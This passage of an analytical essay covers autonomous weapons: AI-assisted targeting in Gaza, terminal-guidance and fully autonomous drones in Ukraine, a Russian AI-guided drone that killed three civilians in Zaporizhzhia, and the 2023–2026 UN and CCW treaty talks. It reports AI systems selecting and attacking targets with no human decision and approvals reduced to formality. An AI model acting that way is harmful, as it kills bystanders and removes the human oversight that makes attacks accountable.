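If the officers are right, the human approval was largely a formality. Someone who sees only a name and a mark has no independent reason to refuse, and automation bias makes refusal even less likely. Carefully reviewing every name would also have slowed the process, and speed was part of its purpose. Abraham cites a 2021 book by an Israeli general whom he identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200. The book proposed using machines to overcome a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

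The case supports the ICRC's 2018 warning about unchecked software output and weakens the assumption that better data will spare civilians. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz as saying that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". An army that finds targets faster may strike more of them, even if each strike is more precise.

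### Drones that finish an attack alone

Drones now do much of the killing in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said they accounted for about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it does not measure how many are autonomous.

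The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching its camera feed, so the radio link is the drone's main weakness. If a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a tank with a jammer that blocks signals within 500 metres, the pilot loses control about 18 seconds before impact. An ordinary drone will then probably miss if the tank moves.

Terminal guidance software avoids this problem. The pilot marks the tank on the screen while the link still works, and the software then tracks it from one camera frame to the next and steers the drone towards it. The drone no longer needs the pilot for the last 18 seconds. By the ICRC's definition this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has already chosen the specific target. The attack also stays close to what the pilot intended, since very little can change in 18 seconds, but the pilot can no longer call it off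 if a civilian appears.

Jamming also creates pressure to let drones choose their own targets. If the enemy can cut the link ten kilometres from the front, the pilot loses contact before seeing anything to mark. The drone must then turn back, fly to a fixed point or find a target by itself. An army that already has software for recognising and following vehicles may be tempted by the last option. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that Heyns was right about the appeal of weapons that need no communications link.

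*Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни* (Коваленко, 2025), which retells a Financial Times article, reported in June 2025 that Ukrainian drones with AI were hitting Russian targets without a pilot. "Without a pilot" might mean that the software chose the target, or only that it finished an attack a pilot had begun. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reported that AI helped drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator.

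The use of such drones is nevertheless growing. In LB.ua's October 2026 interview *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped"), Maksym Savanevskyi discussed why jamming may become less effective and what decoy targets can achieve. Decoys might deceive software that matches shapes, which would give armies a new reason to put a person back in charge of choosing targets.

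The best evidence therefore suggests that in 2026 people choose most targets and software increasingly completes the attack. These drones fit Heyns's worry about military pressure eroding restraint better than his worry about machines deciding whom to kill.

### A Ukrainian test against soldiers

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone manufacturer Aero Center, told New Scientist about a single Ukrainian test of quadcopters programmed to fly to the front line. There they were to switch on an AI "Terminator" mode and attack any target they found in a set area. Pilots later sent ordinary drones to inspect the result and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds that the drones destroyed a truck and that the test took place two years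 earlier, which would put it around 2024.

If the account is accurate, these were autonomous weapons that attacked and killed people. Humans chose the area and launched the drones, but had no role after that. A mode that attacks anything in an area would also attack any civilians there, and nobody reported that it could recognise a soldier who was surrendering or badly wounded. The test is therefore relevant to nearly all the ICRC's concerns, including the lack of any human decision about the people who died.

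But the evidence is weak. It comes from one person, whose company sells drones, and the inspection could show only that soldiers were dead. On an active front, something else might have killed them. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and that people always made the key decisions. This suggests that such attacks had not become normal practice in his unit, though it is consistent with Kokhanovskyi's account of a one-time test.

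### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

The best physical evidence comes from a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported it in August, and most other outlets repeated its account, so their agreement adds little corroboration. According to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a small winged drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone exploded near the station. Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026) reports that one of the dead was a 19-year-old student.

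In the drone's wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia for running AI programs. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the object-recognition code on it was unencrypted and still readable. Walla wrote that the module had been trained to recognise gas tanks and to navigate using images of the terrain. The investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a rough target, such as a petrol station, where the software took over, looked for objects such as propane tanks and steered towards one.

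Katola's title and Ruberry's (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, make the human role sound smaller than it was. According to the investigators, people chose the petrol station and the kind of object to hit, and the software selected the particular tank. The drone therefore probably meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, but it was far less autonomous than the Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly were.

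A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so if the attack was unlawful, the main wrong was probably the human decision to send a drone there. Better recognition software would only have made the drone more likely to hit a propane tank in the middle of a city. As far as anyone has reported, the software did not mistake the three victims for soldiers. They died because an attack on the propane tank went wrong, so the case is better evidence about reliability and danger to bystanders than about machines misjudging people.

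Ruberry noted that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets. This also supports Heyns's fear that the technology would spread. A moratorium on producing weapons would not have stopped the sale of a small computer with many civilian uses.

The evidence that the drone carried recognition software is strong, because investigators examined the hardware and the Times published photographs of it. The claim that the software steered the final approach depends more on the judgement of Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI, which is a weaker claim than saying it had fielded fully autonomous drones.

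### The cases and the later appeals

The ICRC has relied much less on these incidents than the campaigners have. It asked for binding rules in May 2021, two months after the panel submitted its report on Libya, but its case would be just as strong if human operators had controlled every Kargu-2 used there.

In its 2026 answers on military AI, the ICRC made the broader claim that new technologies "often increase risks and cause significant harm" instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. The Gaza and Zaporizhzhia cases are consistent with this, but a few cases cannot show how often it happens. On 20 November the ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules after the review conference failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate them. The joint UN and ICRC appeals have a similar basis in law and ethics and do not depend on a confirmed killing by an autonomous weapon.

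### Checking who chose the target

UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* states, "An autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one." The damage looks the same too, so someone on the ground in Libya could have watched a Kargu-2 dive without knowing whether an operator was steering it.

Radio signals give only limited evidence of whether a drone or its pilot chose the target. If monitors detect no link in the last seconds, the drone may have found its own target, or it may have been following a tank that a pilot marked earlier. Detecting a link doesn't prove that the pilot chose the target, because the drone may only have been sending back pictures while its software made the choice.

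Investigators can learn more from wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but a loitering munition usually destroys much of itself when it hits its target. Even an intact computer may show only that the drone could recognise a gas tank, not whether that program was running at the time. If the Russian developers had encrypted the module, investigators might not have learned even that.

The people involved in a strike often have reasons to mislead others about whether a human controlled it. A government accused of breaking an embargo will want to say that a soldier pressed the button, while a manufacturer looking for customers may prefer to say that its weapon didn't need an operator to fire. In Gaza, nobody disputes that people approved the strikes, but there is disagreement about how much thought they gave them. A record of what the operator saw, what the software proposed and how many seconds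 passed before the attack would answer most of these questions. Heyns asked for recording devices in 2013, but the army that carried out the strike would usually hold the recording.

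## From the calls for human control to the demand for a treaty

States' talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva grew out of the 2013 debate on Heyns's report and had been going on for seven years when the UN panel reported on the Kargu-2. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the CCW's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016.

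### The guiding principles of 2018 and 2019

The expert group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's members endorsed all eleven that November. The first principle is that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones. The second, which comes closest to what Heyns and the ICRC had asked for, is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

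The list of principles does not include the phrase "meaningful human control". The principle added in 2019 refers to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon is used lawfully. Another principle mentions a responsible chain of "human command and control", which describes the military hierarchy but does not specify what the person giving the order must know about an attack, or whether anyone must be able to stop it.

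If an officer sends a munition to search a province for a week, the army can satisfy the principle on responsibility by agreeing that the officer will answer for whatever happens. But this use would probably fail the ICRC's 2018 test, because the officer's intentions have so little connection to any particular strike. Governments found it easier to accept that somebody must answer for an attack than to agree on how much that person must control it.

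The principles are not binding. Governments that wanted a treaty treated them as a foundation, while those that did not could cite the first one to argue that existing law was adequate. The group also agreed to consider how the new technology might help armies obey the law, as Arkin had argued it could.

### The Secretary-General's deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the expert group. In a message to its members in March 2019, he called machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and said international law should prohibit them.

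In July 2023, Guterres's policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. This is narrower than his 2019 message because a weapon must meet both conditions to be prohibited. Read literally, the proposal would not prohibit a hypothetical weapon that nobody controls but that always obeys the law, which is the weapon that people who object on grounds of dignity most want to exclude.

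On 5 October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued their first joint appeal. They repeated the 2026 deadline and asked for much the same rules as the ICRC had recommended in 2021. They also called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that must not be crossed. Neither could compel governments to act, but others could use the deadline to judge whether they had.

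The UN and the ICRC renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, four months before their deadline for a treaty. According to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They called the CCW's November conference the clearest available path to binding rules, but did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

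### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, so its votes show how many governments support a proposal that a few reject. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution starts in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member.

| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | States against |
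|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The UN resolutions became more demanding. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York. The resolution of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains. Almost as many states voted for it as had voted for the 2023 resolution.

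That is good evidence that most governments want negotiations, but weaker evidence of what they want to negotiate. The term "instrument" is deliberately broad and covers a political declaration as well as a treaty, and a government can vote for talks without accepting a ban on any particular weapon. The majority also didn't include several of the countries whose participation matters most. Russia voted against the resolution every year, the United States switched from supporting it to opposing it in 2025, and China abstained in 2026.

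### The text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group therefore had to agree on the parts of a document before anyone had decided whether to write it. States asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, but the group took until 4 September 2026.

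The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. They submitted the same statement to the CCW's annual meeting that November, which skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, that were ready to negotiate from the draft by August 2026.

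The final text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system in nearly the same way as the ICRC does, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It leaves out attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, in den Bosch explained two points that could have caused trouble later:

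- What matters is what a system is capable of doing. The group considered definitions based on a system's intended purpose or main function and did not adopt them, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by calling a weapon defensive.
- Choosing a "specific group of targets" means choosing a group that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of objects and the system finds examples of it, the weapon is covered.

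The description would therefore cover a munition that an officer tells to find and attack tanks, but not one that the officer directs at a column of six tanks seen on a particular road. This matches the ICRC's distinction between choosing a target and choosing a target signature, and it is a real achievement after 12 years in which diplomats could not agree on which weapons they were discussing.

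The text is less clear about human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that delegates had been debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The final version requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, so "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Greece preferred the earlier wording, but in another United Nations transcript its delegate accepted the new one because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

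The text requires human control for the purpose of complying with the law, so it does not support the view that a human should decide on a killing even when a machine would have killed lawfully. It also allows control to be direct or indirect, as Italy's delegate pointed out the following week. Indirect control presumably includes setting limits before launch, so the text does not require anyone to be able to intervene in every attack.

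It does list measures that would make the requirement more specific. Armies should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The limits resemble those the ICRC has recommended since 2021, but the text contains no figures and lets each army decide which limits are appropriate.

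Before the report's adoption, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that its references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The ICRC welcomed the same passage as an affirmation that humans must retain control over the use of force. The wording is compatible with both statements, which is probably why the group could agree on it.

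### What delegations removed in the last week

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a few days later, shows how much of the draft had disappeared. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought forward major changes at the last minute. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and others listed what the group had lost:

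- requirements for the weapons to be reliable and predictable, and for people to be able to explain and trace what they do;
- a rule that a human must authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets;
- legal reviews after a weapon has been modified;
- clear language prohibiting weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit;
- references to ethical considerations.

Several of these addressed problems critics had identified years earlier. Reviews after modification would cover weapons that keep learning, and traceability would help investigators find out who or what chose a target.

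In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja notes that the group repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but could not agree. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the text is still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea, but an engineer may understand that a weapon sometimes behaves erratically in towns without being able to predict what it will do in a particular town, and the text no longer plainly prohibits sending it there.

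The references to ethics may have been the easiest to give up because they imposed no duties. But their removal matters for the ICRC's 2018 argument, which based human control on ethics as well as law. The governments that wanted only to restate existing law had removed the ethical part of that argument, which might have justified going beyond existing law.

### Why governments disagree

The United States explained its position in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It wanted a non-binding document because states could apply one without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice change. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

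Heyns's moratorium, read literally, would have stopped the use of missile defences that nobody wanted to ban, and a mistake like that would be hard to correct in a treaty. But if a document is easy to revise, states can also easily weaken it when a war begins, which is when its limits would matter.

The argument about speed is weaker, because the American timetable was slow. The United States proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol by November 2027. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force less than three years after states adopted it in 1995. On the same schedule, the seven countries' protocol would have entered into force in 2030, only months after the first American version. Their timetable was optimistic,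 but it is also optimistic to assume that armies apply voluntary rules immediately.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new preventive restrictions, since IHL already applies to weapons that use AI. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods. Russia is right that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon an army uses. But that law does not specify how many hours a munition may search for a target, and if every government chooses its own form of control, no outsider can say that a particular army has too little. Austria argued for common rules, warning that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

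India opposed the first General Assembly resolution but described the September text as a strong and balanced foundation. It wanted the expert group to have enough time to continue deliberating and to let governments compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technology and against parallel sets of rules. India, which has nuclear-armed neighbours on two sides, also said that states live in "different security realities".

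In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous weapons. But its working paper that year counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could expand its own capabilities by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban without giving up anything it was likely to build. In September 2026 it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all.

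Israel voted against the October resolution. Its delegate had told the preparatory meeting that the expert group's report does not prejudge the nature of any future document, and that Israel was ready to continue discussions in the CCW. Turkey said more bluntly that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

Supporters of a treaty relied heavily on the time already spent on discussions. Ireland, New Zealand and others refused to accept another mandate for discussion only, and Panama suggested that if the group got one anyway, it should meet for no more than five days a year. The ICRC's delegate repeatedly stressed that the old mandate was over. The ICRC also argued that states should settle the missing prohibitions during negotiations instead of delaying because of them.

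Singapore raised the most difficult objection for supporters of a treaty. It agreed that many people regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons did not join. Some supporters had already moved towards this position. Switzerland and Norway both wanted a binding instrument but were willing to combine it with political commitments or practical guidelines.

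### The review conference of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and ended early on Saturday 21 November after talks through the night. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument. That description is looser than the title, because a government that is open to negotiations may still reject the result. Even so, 98 is far more than the two states that explicitly backed Heyns's moratorium in 2013.

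Delegates had three proposals for the expert group's next mandate before them, and adopted a fourth version. 日本時事新聞 compared them using the conference's working papers and the adopted final document:

| Mandate | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
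| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of unspecified nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

In its final document, the conference asked the group to draw up, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the principles and requirements of IHL apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs further codification and development. In its report, it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also formally endorsed the September elements.

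The new mandate is some progress because it covers the instrument itself, while the previous one covered only elements. Switzerland's foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots described it as the lowest common denominator, as Ziegler reported. The timetable supports the campaigners' view. The group took 30 days of formal meetings to agree on the elements, and it now has 20 days to turn them into a complete instrument, decide whether to restore what it removed in September, and settle the instrument's legal form, a question it has avoided since it began.

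Members could not even adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and they dropped the introductory part of their final declaration because they disagreed about it. The final document does not name the countries that objected. Jurist reported that Russia raised procedural objections during the week and argued that existing law already governs the technology.

### What consensus does to the text

Most decisions in the CCW pass by consensus without a vote, even if some members are unenthusiastic. But governments content with the present situation have a strong advantage because it continues if the talks fail. They can wait, while governments that want new rules have to offer concessions.

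The advantage grows as a deadline approaches. After three years of work, the supporters of a treaty accepted the September deletions because the alternative was to go to the review conference with nothing. The same thing happened in November, when the final document did not contain the word "negotiate" even though nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban. Both outcomes were arguably better than failure, since the definition of the weapons and the list of measures survived. But they also showed countries that threatening to block a text in the final days works.

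India's worry about stigma suggests that states might use this power because a treaty can affect them even if they don't join it. A CCW protocol binds only those that join, so a government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could stay out. In May 2026 the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties, although the CCW has 128 members. But a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for countries that never signed it, discourage allies from hosting or buying it, and over time support a claim that customary law prohibits it.

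States that want a binding ban could negotiate in another forum. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for nuclear weapons in 2017, under rules that let a majority adopt the text. A treaty negotiated this way could include the ICRC's prohibitions in full. Russia considers discussions in other forums counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also cautioned against moving the discussions, because a smaller group might leave out states with different security interests.

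The mine treaty supports both sides of this argument. More than 160 states joined, and anti-personnel mines became much less acceptable even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw, mainly because of the threat from neighbouring Russia, which the treaty did not bind. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because drones are already so important in the war in Ukraine.

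### How much of the two calls survived

The November outcome does not include the pause Heyns asked for, so states may continue to test, produce, buy and use autonomous weapons while the expert group writes its instrument. Heyns also wanted an expert panel to report within a year, but the group's report on the legal form of an instrument is due 15 years after his call.

The larger change is in who bears the burden of proof. Heyns placed it on those who want to deploy the weapons, whereas the United States, in its paper, and Russia, in its statement, assume that new limits need justification and the weapons do not. Requiring consensus has the same effect in practice, because supporters of a limit must persuade every member, while armies that want to field the weapons need to persuade only their own governments.

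The ICRC's position fared better. Governments have largely accepted its description of the weapons, its insistence that humans remain accountable, and its list of operational limits, but neither of its proposed prohibitions. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support in the expert group but did not reach the final text, and the ban on weapons that target people was already missing from the draft the ICRC commented on in August. The September text would not forbid an army from running a sentry gun in autonomous mode if the army judged its use lawful.

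The treaty talks now barely address Heyns's concern about policing, which leaves open the protection gap he warned of in 2016. The September text ties control and human judgement to the law that applies in armed conflict, so even if the group turns it into a binding protocol in 2028, it would probably not cover a police force's use of such a weapon against a demonstration.
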